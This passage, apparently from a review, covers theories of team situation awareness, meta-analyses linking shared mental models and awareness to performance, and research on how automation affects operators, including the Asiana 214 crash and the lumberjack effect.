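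Salas and colleagues thought that team situation awareness was more than the sum of individual awareness, because it also included team processes, above all communication. Members tell one another what they notice and hear how others interpret it, which changes how they see the situation and what they notice next. Talking can also make up for the limits of one person's experience. On this account, if members stop passing on what they see, or nobody questions a colleague's interpretation, the process has failed even if nobody lacks information yet, and gaps in knowledge are likely to follow. Endsley does not deny that these processes matter. *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams* (Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues, 2010), a chapter she co-wrote, also holds that researchers need to integrate individual and team factors.

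The third answer extends awareness beyond individual heads. Artman and Garbis proposed in 1998 that a team builds a model of the situation that is partly shared and partly distributed among its members, with some of it held in the artefacts they use. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues developed this idea into a set of propositions in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006), starting with the example of a fire crew at a chemical leak. A handheld gas analyser senses the gas, compares its level with a threshold and indicates a hazard. The firefighter holding it reads the meter, concludes that the level is dangerous and decides to get out. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in a doorway, infers that the whole crew is at risk and orders a defensive response.

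Nobody in this story has the whole picture, and the commander has not read the meter. The analyser, the firefighter and the commander hold different information because they serve different purposes, but the information fits together well enough to get people out. For Stanton and colleagues, situation awareness is "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", and it belongs primarily to the system. It is normal for members' views to differ. A failure occurs when knowledge does not reach the place where it is needed for the task, or when the members' views are incompatible.

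Suppose the firefighter never looks at the analyser, but it also transmits its reading, and the commander calls the crew out in time. By Endsley's definition, team awareness was poor because the firefighter's job included knowing the gas level; the crew escaped thanks to a backup. In Salas's terms, communication repaired a gap in one member's awareness. In the distributed account, there may have been no failure, because one agent can compensate for another's poor awareness.

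Endsley's and Salas's accounts were about people, but the first proposition of the distributed account is that human and non-human agents both hold situation awareness. Stanton and colleagues qualify this by saying that devices are aware "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually-relevant information". In that sense a thermometer is aware of the temperature, so this version of the concept transfers to machines, but only by definition. Stanton and colleagues also allow another reading of the fire example, in which the analyser only perceives, the firefighter comprehends and the commander projects.

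Stanton and colleagues studied such a system at full size at HMS Dryad, a Royal Navy school with a simulated operations room of a Type 23 frigate. An observer sat behind an officer and plugged into the console to hear the radio traffic. The researchers then interviewed an expert about the decisions in each scenario, extracted 64 "knowledge objects" such as threat, range, radar and intent, and linked them in a network. Of the twelve objects with at least five links each, ten were active when the ship was engaging a target and five when it was identifying one.

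The network shows what information the ship needs in each phase of a battle, but not whether the people on watch had it. The same diagram could describe an alert crew or a confused one. The network is therefore closer to the list of requirements Endsley starts from than to a SAGAT score. The researchers suggest colouring the objects to show who holds each one as a mission unfolds, which would bring it closer to a measure of awareness.

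They do make one testable claim. If members must spend time explaining their mental models to one another, awareness may get worse, because the talk delays action and brings up knowledge that nobody needs at that moment. Salas and colleagues consider communication the critical component, so they would presumably expect more of it to help, at least up to a point.

### Two controllers and fourteen facts

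Which of two teams is better off can depend on the account used, as another invented example shows. A radar controller instructs pilots, and a planner arranges with neighbouring sectors when and at what height aircraft will arrive. The radar controller currently needs ten facts for the job, and the planner needs eight. They both need four of the same facts, including the height of the next arrival, so there are 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different facts.

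In pair A, both controllers know only the four common facts. In pair B, the radar controller knows the six facts that only the radar job requires, plus two of the common ones. The planner knows the four facts that only the planning job requires, plus the other two common ones.

| Facts known correctly (invented) | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts that both know, of 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Radar controller's required facts, of 10 | 4 | 8 |
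| Planner's required facts, of 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Different facts known to at least one of them, of 14 | 4 | 14 |

The two controllers in Pair A have perfect shared situation awareness because they agree and are right about everything they both need to know. Their team situation awareness is still poor, since one knows 40 percent of what the job requires and the other 50 percent. Pair B has no shared awareness, but its members know 80 and 75 percent of what they need. A researcher who asked only about the common facts would wrongly rate Pair A higher.

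Perfect team awareness guarantees perfect shared awareness, because people who know everything their jobs require also know the facts those jobs have in common, but the reverse is not true. The counts also give every fact equal weight, even though the one fact missing in a control room may be about the most important aircraft.

If each controller in pair B passes on two facts, both will know everything they need. Talking won't help pair A, because neither controller knows any of the other ten facts. This is a point in favour of Salas and colleagues, since scores taken at one instant don't show whether a pair is about to improve.

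If a screen in pair A's room displays all fourteen facts but neither controller has looked at it, the room as a whole holds everything, just as pair B does. Endsley (2015) objects to the distributed account on this ground. She argues that data on a display are not awareness, and that the account makes it seem enough for the information to be somewhere in the system. Stanton and colleagues had written that the links between agents matter more than the agents themselves, and that members need to know who is likely to hold what, so her objection does not quite match their claim. But somebody still has to decide when a fact has reached the person who needs it, and this seems to bring back Endsley's question of what each member knows.

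The value of looking at the whole system is clearer when the problem starts in a device. Stanton, Salmon and Walker give the example of Air France flight 447, where the cockpit systems lost track of the airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots did not know why. An analysis that began with the pilots' awareness would start after the problem had already developed in the cockpit systems.

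SAGAT could supply the table's individual figures if the simulator froze both controllers' stations at once and each controller answered the questions for their own job. This is impossible in the field. Salmon and colleagues wanted a method that could assess people in different places at the same time, capture both individual and team awareness, and run in real time. None of the techniques they reviewed could do all of this, and they recommended combining several.

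### A folk model?

In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), John Flach objected to circular explanations, in which investigators infer from a pilot's mistake that the pilot had lost situation awareness, then blame the mistake on that loss. He warned against treating situation awareness as something in the operator's mind that causes behaviour.

The review of 200 mishaps is open to this objection if its authors inferred the lack of awareness from the mishaps themselves.

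Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) broadened the criticism in *Human factors and folk models*. They argue that a folk model substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. Such a model cannot be falsified, and people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant for. Their main example is complacency, operators' supposed tendency to monitor automation less closely, but both critics and defenders have applied the argument to situation awareness. "The crew lost awareness of the mode" may give an investigator no more information than "the crew did not notice the mode". Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

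Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, replied that a large body of experiments supports these constructs. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. Situation awareness in particular has a ground truth, since an operator's belief about an aircraft's height is either right or wrong. They also argued that a construct cannot be falsified, because it is not a statement of fact, but that it can fail to be useful for prediction.

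The critics are right that a report is circular when its only evidence of lost awareness is the accident, and laboratory studies cannot change that. But Parasuraman and colleagues are right that the circularity is avoidable. A SAGAT score does not depend on how the episode ends, so experiments could find that it is unrelated to performance. The three levels also partly provide the breakdown into parts that Dekker and Hollnagel asked for.

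However, if researchers keep situation awareness as a construct because it predicts things, as this reply implies, an investigator cannot find its loss in the wreckage the way they might find a cracked bolt. SAGAT, SPAM and SART also measure different things, so a successful prediction from one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Endsley later reviewed the criticisms of her model and attributed them to misunderstandings. When Dekker objected that inquests and courts were now blaming people for losing situation awareness, researchers on the distributed side replied in *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) that systems, not people, lose it. This view may be fairer to the pilot, but the reasoning is still circular if an investigator's only evidence that the system lost awareness is the crash.

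## How well the theories predict human performance

Parasuraman and colleagues argued that shared mental models and situation awareness are worth keeping because they predict things, so it matters how well they predict. Single experiments rarely settle this, because most have only a few dozen teams or operators and their results vary widely. A meta-analysis averages the correlations from many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. The averages for human crews are also the baseline for human-AI teams. If a prediction is only modestly accurate for human crews, similar accuracy in human-AI teams doesn't show that it has failed to transfer.

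### Team cognition and performance

The first large analysis, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), combined 65 studies of 3,738 teams. It covered "team cognition", which includes both shared mental models and transactive memory, a team's knowledge of who knows what. Members with good transactive memory may know quite different things, as long as they know whom to ask. Team cognition correlated at .33 with performance. In 2017 Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues enlarged the collection to 128 studies, and the 107 correlations with performance averaged .30.

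These are observed correlations, calculated from the scores as they stand. Both papers also give higher, corrected ones, which for the update is .35. The correction is needed because imperfect measures make a relationship look weaker than it is. A measure's reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how consistent its results are, and

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

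If both measures have a reliability of .86, for example, a true correlation of .35 will be observed as .35 × .86 = .30. Many studies did not report reliabilities, so the researchers used the spread of values from those that did. The corrected correlation estimates how closely a team's cognition is related to its performance, while the observed correlation shows how well existing measures predict performance.

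An observed correlation of .30 explains 9 percent of the variance in team performance, because the proportion explained is the square of the correlation. If teams are split into halves on each score, and the scores are normally distributed, about 60 of every 100 teams in the better half on team cognition will also be in the better half on performance, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

The correlation also varies between settings. The update gives an 80 percent credibility interval of .16 to .55, which means the corrected correlation should fall within this range in about eight out of ten settings. Team cognition explains less than 3 percent of the variance at the bottom of the range and 30 percent at the top. (The 95 percent confidence interval, .31 to .39, is much narrower because it describes only the uncertainty about the average.) The relationship is therefore almost always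 positive, but its strength is hard to predict for any particular kind of team.

In 2010, transactive memory predicted performance better than the similarity and accuracy of mental models did, with observed correlations of .37 and .28. By 2017, the number of studies had doubled and the ranking had reversed, with correlations of .25 for transactive memory and .33 for mental models. If the earlier data stayed the same, the newly added studies must have averaged only about .17 for transactive memory and about .37 for mental models. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that today's specialized and dispersed teams depend more on a common understanding. That may be so, but the ranking could easily reverse again as more studies are added.

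The 2010 breakdown by type of team is awkward for a theory meant to explain crews who must act together under time pressure. The similarity and accuracy of mental models correlated with performance at only .23 in action teams, which include combat crews, compared with .35 in teams that mainly make decisions and .47 in project teams. Only three studies covered project teams, however.

The correlation also depended on how researchers measured performance. Team cognition correlated at .38 with ratings by supervisors, assessors or the teams themselves, but at .28 with objective results such as the number of targets destroyed. For mental models alone, the correlation with objective results was .23. Raters may give higher marks to a team whose members seem to understand one another, whatever the team achieves. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also point out that ratings may be fairer, because objective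 results depend more on things outside a team's control.

### Why the structure of knowledge matters

In a smaller meta-analysis of 23 studies, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus looked only at the similarity of mental models and compared ways of measuring it. Some methods, such as Pathfinder, capture how a person organizes knowledge, while others, such as rating scales, capture only how strongly people hold particular views. Similarity correlated with team process, such as coordination, at .28 when measured with Pathfinder and at .05 when measured with methods that did not capture this organization.

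The difference makes sense if coordination depends on how team members connect concepts. Two pilots may both rate altitude callouts as very important, but if only one links them to the briefed approach, they will expect the callouts at different moments. Comparing their networks would reveal this mismatch, which a rating scale would miss.

There is little evidence for this explanation, however. Only three studies, with 116 teams in total, used Pathfinder to predict process. Results from the nine studies that did not measure structure varied so much that their credibility interval runs from −.31 to .42, and the average of .05 describes few of them well. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus themselves warned against fine-grained conclusions. In their larger analysis the contrast was smaller, with correlations of .26 for measures of structure and .19 for ratings. For the accuracy of mental models, the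 correlation was lower for measures of structure (.18) than for ratings (.32).

The methods also predicted performance equally well, which is odd. The correlation was .28 with Pathfinder and .27 without any measure of structure. If shared models help a team by improving its coordination, a measure unrelated to coordination should not predict results equally well. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus infer that the content of knowledge contributes to performance by itself. Alternatively, some questionnaires may partly record how well members think things are going. One of their examples asks members whether "We understand each other", and a team that has been winning is likely to say yes.

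A later meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021), fits this suspicion. It reports subgroups whose weighted average correlations are about .33 for studies that asked for perceptions and .21 for studies that measured structure. Researchers usually measure transactive memory by asking for perceptions, so the gap may partly reflect what the studies measured rather than how they measured it. Still, measuring structure is the method closest to the definition of a mental model, and it gives the lower correlation, which accounts for 4 to 5 percent of the variance.

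### Conditions that strengthen or weaken the link

Niler and colleagues mainly wanted to know when team cognition matters most. They reasoned that it should matter less when something else can coordinate a team. With a clear chain of command, for example, members know who decides, so they can work together even if they see the task differently.

Some results fit this idea. The observed correlation with performance was .29 in teams without a clear leader and .24 in teams with one. It was .34 in teams that depended heavily on outsiders and .27 in more self-contained ones. It was .35 in teams of mixed gender, age or ethnicity and .27 in uniform teams.

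By the same reasoning, shared knowledge should matter most to people who work apart, because they cannot watch one another. Niler and colleagues found the opposite. The correlation was .30 for teams working at the same time and .18 for those on different schedules. It was .30 for teams in one place, .23 for dispersed teams, and .20 for teams in one place that communicated electronically. (The paper's abstract is easy to misread on this point, because it lists the figures for undispersed teams under the word "dispersion".)

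Teams that differ in one of these ways often also differ in how researchers measured their cognition. When Niler and colleagues controlled for measurement, only the two kinds of dispersion clearly explained further differences between studies. This finding rests on only six correlations from teams whose members worked on different schedules and three from geographically dispersed teams, and the two kinds of dispersion tend to occur together. If the finding holds up, it is relevant to human-AI teams, whose members usually communicate through a screen or headset.

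The correlation did not clearly differ between teams that had existed for hours (.27) and teams that had existed for years (.25). This is some reassurance that findings from the many experiments with newly formed student teams apply to established teams, but it does not suggest that shared knowledge becomes more valuable as crews gain experience.

### Soldiers and air traffic controllers

In the Singapore Army study, Lim and Klein sent their 71 combat teams round a jungle circuit with six tasks, such as securing a road junction, laying an ambush and evacuating casualties. Assessors rated how efficiently and how well each team did each task. Similarity correlated with performance at .29 for taskwork models and .21 for teamwork models. For accuracy, the correlations were .42 and .23. The .21 is significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a relationship in the predicted direction.

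On these figures, being right about the task seems to matter more than agreeing about it, but part of that apparent advantage was a difference between battalions. The teams came from three battalions with different commanders, trainers and assessors, and battalion alone explained 29 percent of the variance in performance. After Lim and Klein controlled for battalion, the similarity and accuracy of taskwork models together explained another 19 percent, and similarity had the larger weight. The corresponding figure for teamwork models was 10 percent.

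Lim and Klein also expected similarity to help more when the models were accurate, since a team that agrees on the wrong priorities should not benefit from agreeing. They found no sign of this for either taskwork or teamwork models. Mathieu and colleagues did find it for teamwork models in a 2005 laboratory study. The Singapore study may have been too small to detect the effect, and its teams also varied little in how much their members agreed. Taskwork similarity had a mean of .20 and a standard deviation of only .04, so most teams lay between .16 and .24. Because all the recruits had fairly low agreement, the study cannot show how crews perform when their members agree closely.

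Air traffic control towers are closer to the expert teams that the theory was meant to explain. Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, measured the mental models of 306 controllers and compared them with the safety and efficiency records of 47 airports. One model covered how the goals of different tower positions depend on one another, and the other covered which cues call for which strategies. Neither had a significant linear relationship with safety or efficiency.

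The two models did interact, in that the relationship between agreement on one and a tower's record depended on how far the controllers agreed on the other. Smith-Jentsch and colleagues had expected an interaction, so they were not just searching for a pattern after the main result failed. Studies that measure only one model, or average two, would miss the interaction.

The lack of a linear relationship is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. With 47 towers, a study has only about a 54 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .30 and a 29 percent chance of detecting one of .21. Serious safety lapses are presumably rare at any one tower, so a tower's record is a noisy measure of how safely its controllers work.

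### Two averages for situation awareness

Researchers openly disagree about the evidence on situation awareness. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) covered 243 studies, mainly to compare SAGAT, which freezes the simulation, with SPAM, which keeps it running. Endsley found that the two predicted performance equally well. SAGAT was more sensitive (94 percent versus 64 percent), meaning that its scores more often differed when awareness should have differed, for instance after training. She also found that SPAM intruded on the task in 40 percent of studies. She concluded that SAGAT is highly sensitive, reliable and predictive.

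Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected to how Endsley had assessed prediction. (Their critique has the earlier date because her article appeared online before it appeared in print.) Endsley gave a paper a score of 1 if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was positive and statistically significant, half a point if its best result was marginal, and zero only if no result was even marginal. She calculated the average correlation from only the significant and marginal results.

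Suppose, for example, that researchers test 24 operators and find correlations of .40, .20 and .05 between awareness and three measures of performance. With 24 people, a correlation must reach about .34 to be significant on a one-tailed test, and about .27 to be marginal. Only the .40 passes either threshold, so the study would receive the full score, and its average would be .40 instead of .22. No study of this size could contribute a value below about .27, however weak the true relationship.

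That sample size is typical. The papers that Bakdash and colleagues examined had a median sample of 24 and reported a median of three results. They calculated that if the true correlation is .29, a study of 24 people has a 41 percent chance of a significant result on any one test, but a 79 percent chance of at least one in three tests. Even with no relationship, ten independent tests would produce at least one significant result 40 percent of the time. The score therefore depends heavily on how many results a paper reports.

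Bakdash and colleagues then recalculated the average correlation from 38 of Endsley's 46 papers on prediction, using all 241 correlations that the papers reported in detail. The average fell from .46 to .29, and 222 of the 241 were below .46.

Endsley selected results on the reasonable grounds that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". A controller's knowledge of the weather may have nothing to do with how quickly he or she answers the radio, and the theory does not predict that the two will correlate. Most studies also measure only a few aspects of performance, so they may miss the one that a particular kind of awareness affects. Averaging the correlations between every pair of awareness and performance measures would then understate the relationships that the theory does predict.

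But a researcher has to decide which pairs are relevant before seeing the results, or at least without using them. Researchers who count only the significant pairs as relevant can dismiss every failed prediction as irrelevant. Bakdash and colleagues note that someone could just as well count only the non-significant results as relevant and conclude that awareness is unrelated to performance.

Their analysis also allows a rough check of Endsley's explanation. If irrelevant pairs were the main reason for the low average, correlations should vary a good deal within a single paper, where the same people provide both relevant and irrelevant pairs. Nearly four fifths of the variance in the true correlations was instead between papers. This suggests that differences in task, participants or method matter more than a mixture of relevant and irrelevant pairs, but it is not decisive, because whole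 studies may have chosen unsuitable measures of performance.

The critique also has limits. Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed Endsley's papers instead of searching the literature afresh. Ten of the papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as though they came from different people, which makes their results hard to interpret. Fourteen papers also mentioned 139 further results between them without giving details, generally because the results were not significant. Including these would probably have lowered the average further.

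Bakdash (2021) then led a systematic review of 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was .26, with a plausible range for individual results of −.15 to .60. Bakdash and colleagues describe the relationship as weak on average, warn that improving awareness may not improve performance much, and suggest that the major theories may need revision.

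A more recent meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Only some of its 265 correlations concern performance, because the meta-analysis also covers seven possible influences on awareness.

All these averages rest on the assumption that performance rises steadily with awareness, which may be wrong. In a 2021 study of simulated air combat, Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues reported a curvilinear relationship between team situation awareness and performance. A correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, so it can understate a relationship that is steep over part of the range and flat elsewhere.

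### Comparing like with like

The correlation of .35 for team cognition is corrected for unreliability, but Bakdash and colleagues describe no such correction in their method for the .26 for situation awareness, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. The observed correlations are closer together.

| Relationship with performance | Observed correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
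| Team cognition, 107 correlations (2017) | .30 | 9% |
| Similarity of mental models, 19 correlations (2010) | .29 | 8% |
| Similarity or accuracy of mental models, objective performance only (2010) | .23 | 5% |
| Situation awareness, 678 correlations (2021) | .26 | 7% |
| Situation awareness, 38 of Endsley's papers, all results | .29 | 8% |
| Situation awareness, Endsley's average of selected results | .46 | 21% |

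Apart from the last row, the two ideas predict performance about equally well, but researchers describe similar correlations differently. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus call an observed correlation of .33 strong, while Bakdash calls .26 weak.

The ranges also need converting before they can be compared. The team cognition range of .16 to .55 covers 80 percent of settings and uses corrected correlations, whereas the critique of Endsley used 95 percent ranges and uncorrected correlations. As a 95 percent range of uncorrected correlations, team cognition would run from about .05 to .55. If the situation awareness range of −.15 to .60 is also a 95 percent range, it is wider and extends below zero. Some of the extra width may arise because the team analyses usually averaged several results from one study before combining studies.

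### What the correlations leave open

Like the early experiments on shared models, these averages do not show what causes better performance. Skilled controllers probably both know more about the traffic and handle it better, and a controller who lets the traffic become disorganized then has a harder time keeping track of it.

Statistical controls help only a little. In the 2017 update, team cohesion and team process together explained about 12 percent of the variance in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to about 17 percent. The increase of 5 percentage points may underestimate cognition's contribution because, in theory, shared knowledge works largely through process, and controlling for process removes that part. It may also be an overestimate if success leads teams to report that they understand each other. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues calculated these figures from correlations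 in several meta-analyses, so no single set of teams provided all the data.

Awareness can be important even when its correlation with performance is small. In an invented example, the crew loses track of the autopilot mode in 20 of 1,000 approaches. A serious altitude error follows in 5 of those 20 approaches and in 10 of the other 980. The correlation between losing track of the mode and making the error is only .28, which explains about 8 percent of the variance, yet a crew that has lost track is about 25 times as likely to make the error. Even so, if the loss of awareness caused all the extra errors, preventing it would avoid only about 5 of the 15. Bakdash's warning therefore does not follow from the average correlation alone. The benefit of improving awareness depends on how often it fails and how much harm the failures cause. To measure that benefit, researchers need to change awareness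 while holding other things constant, then see whether performance changes.

Small correlations are also easy to miss. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .30 on a standard two-tailed test, a study needs about 85 teams. It needs about 175 to detect a correlation of .21, which is roughly what researchers find when they measure the structure of team knowledge. An experiment with 20 or 30 human-AI teams that finds no significant relationship therefore cannot show that the prediction fails for such teams.

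## What automation does to the operator's awareness

Researchers can use automation to change what an operator knows and study the effects. They can give part of a task to a machine, let the operator watch for a while, then make the machine fail and measure how well the operator takes over. Engineers in aviation and manufacturing had already encountered the problem of operators having to take over when automation fails. At that time, the machine was treated as one more thing the operator had to be aware of, not as a teammate.

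Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can leave operators poorly prepared to take over. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic controller and taking over when it can't cope. Bainbridge noted that people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and that they lose manual skills they no longer use. Someone who controls a plant by hand also understands its current state, while someone who has just taken over must first build up that understanding. She mentioned operators who came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is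 no time for this in an emergency.

Researchers later called this missing picture a lack of situation awareness. But an operator who is only out of practice will also take over badly, so a poor takeover alone does not show that the operator lacked awareness.

### Losing track of the mode

The operator also needs to know the state of the automation itself. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods described mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. A person makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another.

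Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible case of such an error. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 145 knots, for example, a 3.3-degree descent is about 850 feet a minute, so the same two digits would produce a descent nearly four times as steep.

With simple equipment, operators can keep track of the mode by remembering what they last selected. Sarter and Woods pointed out that this no longer works in modern cockpits, where the system may change modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. The pilot then needs both awareness of which mode is active and a mental model of what makes the modes change.

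Asiana Airlines flight 214 shows what can happen when an operator's mental model is wrong. On July 6, 2013, the Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of runway 28L at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The aircraft was too high on the approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, which flies towards the altitude the crew has set. The crew had set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb.

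The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to keep the selected speed, into HOLD mode, in which it leaves the levers where they are. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. At 500 feet the airspeed looked right because it had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, but it was still dropping fast and the engines were at idle. The Flight Safety Foundation calls such indications deceptive. By the time the crew tried to climb away, the aircraft could no longer do so.

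If an instructor had asked this pilot at the gate in Seoul what the autothrottle does after someone pulls the levers to idle in flight level change mode, he would probably have answered wrongly, because he expected it to maintain the speed. Training on the autothrottle might have corrected that belief, but the first officer at Birmingham could not have learned from any training that her captain had changed the mode.

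The wrong model was only part of the cause of the crash. The airspeed was on the display throughout, so a pilot who misunderstood the autothrottle could still have watched the speed and added thrust. The NTSB's probable cause included inadequate monitoring of airspeed, the late decision to abandon the landing, and the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control. The NTSB listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems and Boeing's inadequate description of them as contributing factors.

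### Taking the operator out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether automation reduces awareness even when the operator has the same information. Their participants chose routes for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The researchers varied how much the participants controlled, from deciding everything themselves to having the system decide and act alone. At the three levels in between, the system recommended a route, acted if the participant agreed, or acted unless the participant objected. Then the system failed and everyone had to decide unaided.

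After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to make their first decisions than people who had always decided by hand. Those with intermediate control were less affected. Participants under automation were also less aware of the situation, but only at the level of comprehension. They could still report the basic facts about the routes, so they had been looking at the display, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the journey.

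The displays were the same in every condition and people had evidently read them, so Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. This is a clear case of the out-of-the-loop problem, because people were slow to take over even though they had been paying attention. It also shows why distinguishing the three levels of situation awareness is useful, since testing perception alone would not have revealed the problem.

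Four years later, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported more mixed results. The experiment divided a simulated control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and assigned these functions to thirty participants or the computer in various combinations. Automating the last step helped most during normal operation but hurt most after a failure. Participants were more aware of the situation when the computer chose between the options, apparently because they had more time to look at it. So automation can give people more time to think about a situation, even though it can also remove their reason to do so.

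### Stages, levels and degree

To compare such experiments, researchers need a measure of how automated a system is. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank ranked systems by how much the computer decides for itself. At a low level it offers a selection of options, at a higher level it acts unless a person vetoes the action, and at the top level it acts alone. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that a system can automate four stages of a task, each to its own level: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

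Three aids could help the controller in the earlier example, where jet A is climbing towards jet B. The first highlights the two aircraft as a future conflict, which automates the analysis. The second also recommends stopping A's climb at 31,000 feet, and the third also sends that instruction to the pilot unless the controller intervenes. Each aid adds a function to the previous one, so the degree of automation rises from the first to the third.

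Degree of automation is only a rank order, however, and some systems can't be ranked against each other. Suppose one aid analyses every conflict in detail but recommends nothing, while another analyses conflicts crudely but also recommends an action. The first has a higher level of automation at the analysis stage, but the second extends to the decision stage. Nobody knows how many levels of analysis are equivalent to a stage of decision, so these two aids can't be ranked. Even where systems can be ranked, a rise from rank 1 to 2 may add a different amount of automation than a rise from 2 to 3.

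Real work is even harder to classify by level of automation. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe trying to rank six nuclear simulator scenarios by how automated they were. They counted the controllers, protections and automatic programs involved and measured how long each was active. By combining these figures in different ways, they could produce almost any ranking, and none of their indexes matched the ranking that plant experts had made by judgement.

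Some practitioners have stopped using levels of automation. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) quotes an FAA working group's account of airlines that wrote rigid levels into their policies. After some experience, the airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist, because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and flight computer in many ways. They went back to letting pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

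### The taller the tree

Researchers predicted that a higher degree of automation would improve performance while the automation worked but worsen it when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested the prediction in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

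Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and again by outcome, treating two systems as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the more automated system always ranks higher on the outcome and −1 if it always ranks lower. For example, if the most automated of three systems ranks above the other two, which are tied, tau is .82. They averaged tau across the experiments and tested each average with a one-tailed test.

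| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | .51 | <.001 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |
| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −.24 | .056 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction. Onnasch and colleagues considered the lumberjack effect fairly conclusively confirmed but were more cautious about awareness.

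These figures do not measure how large the effects are. An experiment with two systems can only produce a correlation of +1, −1 or 0, so a barely significant difference counts as a perfect correlation, and a real difference that a small experiment missed counts as zero. The square of −.29 is therefore not comparable to the 7 or 8 percent of variance in human performance that awareness explains.

The result for awareness is also fragile. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The reported p value of .049 is one-tailed, and a two-tailed test would give about .10. Some experiments measured awareness with SAGAT or ratings, but Onnasch and colleagues also counted certain errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation, as signs of lost awareness. Flach's objection to circular explanations applies to these error counts.

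Seven of the experiments have figures for both awareness and performance after a breakdown, and when one falls, the other tends to fall too. The correlation calculated from the published values is about .67, but seven experiments are too few to establish it.

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for the point at which automation becomes risky, and found it between analysing information and selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau rose to .68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for performance after a breakdown. They suggested that people who still choose an action have to understand the situation well enough to do so, and that people remember better what they have worked out themselves.

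This explanation fits Endsley and Kiris's finding about passive decisions, and the boundary has become a popular guide for designers. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −.90 is based on those two alone, and Manzey and Onnasch co-authored both. In one of the two, awareness did not change with the degree of automation. These results are weak evidence for the theory's claim about where the danger begins, though the claim may be right.

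### A nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their expertise. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they therefore tested the lumberjack effect on data from licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear power plant.

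Eight crews of three followed operating procedures on paper or with a computerized system at three higher degrees of automation. In each scenario, they first spent about half an hour testing the reactor's pressure relief valves, one of which stuck open. A disturbance then brought the relief valves into use, and an automatic reactor shutdown later did so again. Each time, the crew needed to close a second valve quickly to stop the plant from losing coolant. The procedure system could not continue by itself because the stuck valve prevented the conditions for its next step from being met.

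The degree of automation had no significant effect on the crews' workload or on how fast or how well they dealt with the failure. Their awareness increased with the degree of automation, and this trend accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in awareness. The lumberjack model predicts the opposite, and Jamieson and Skraaning warned designers against applying it to complex work.

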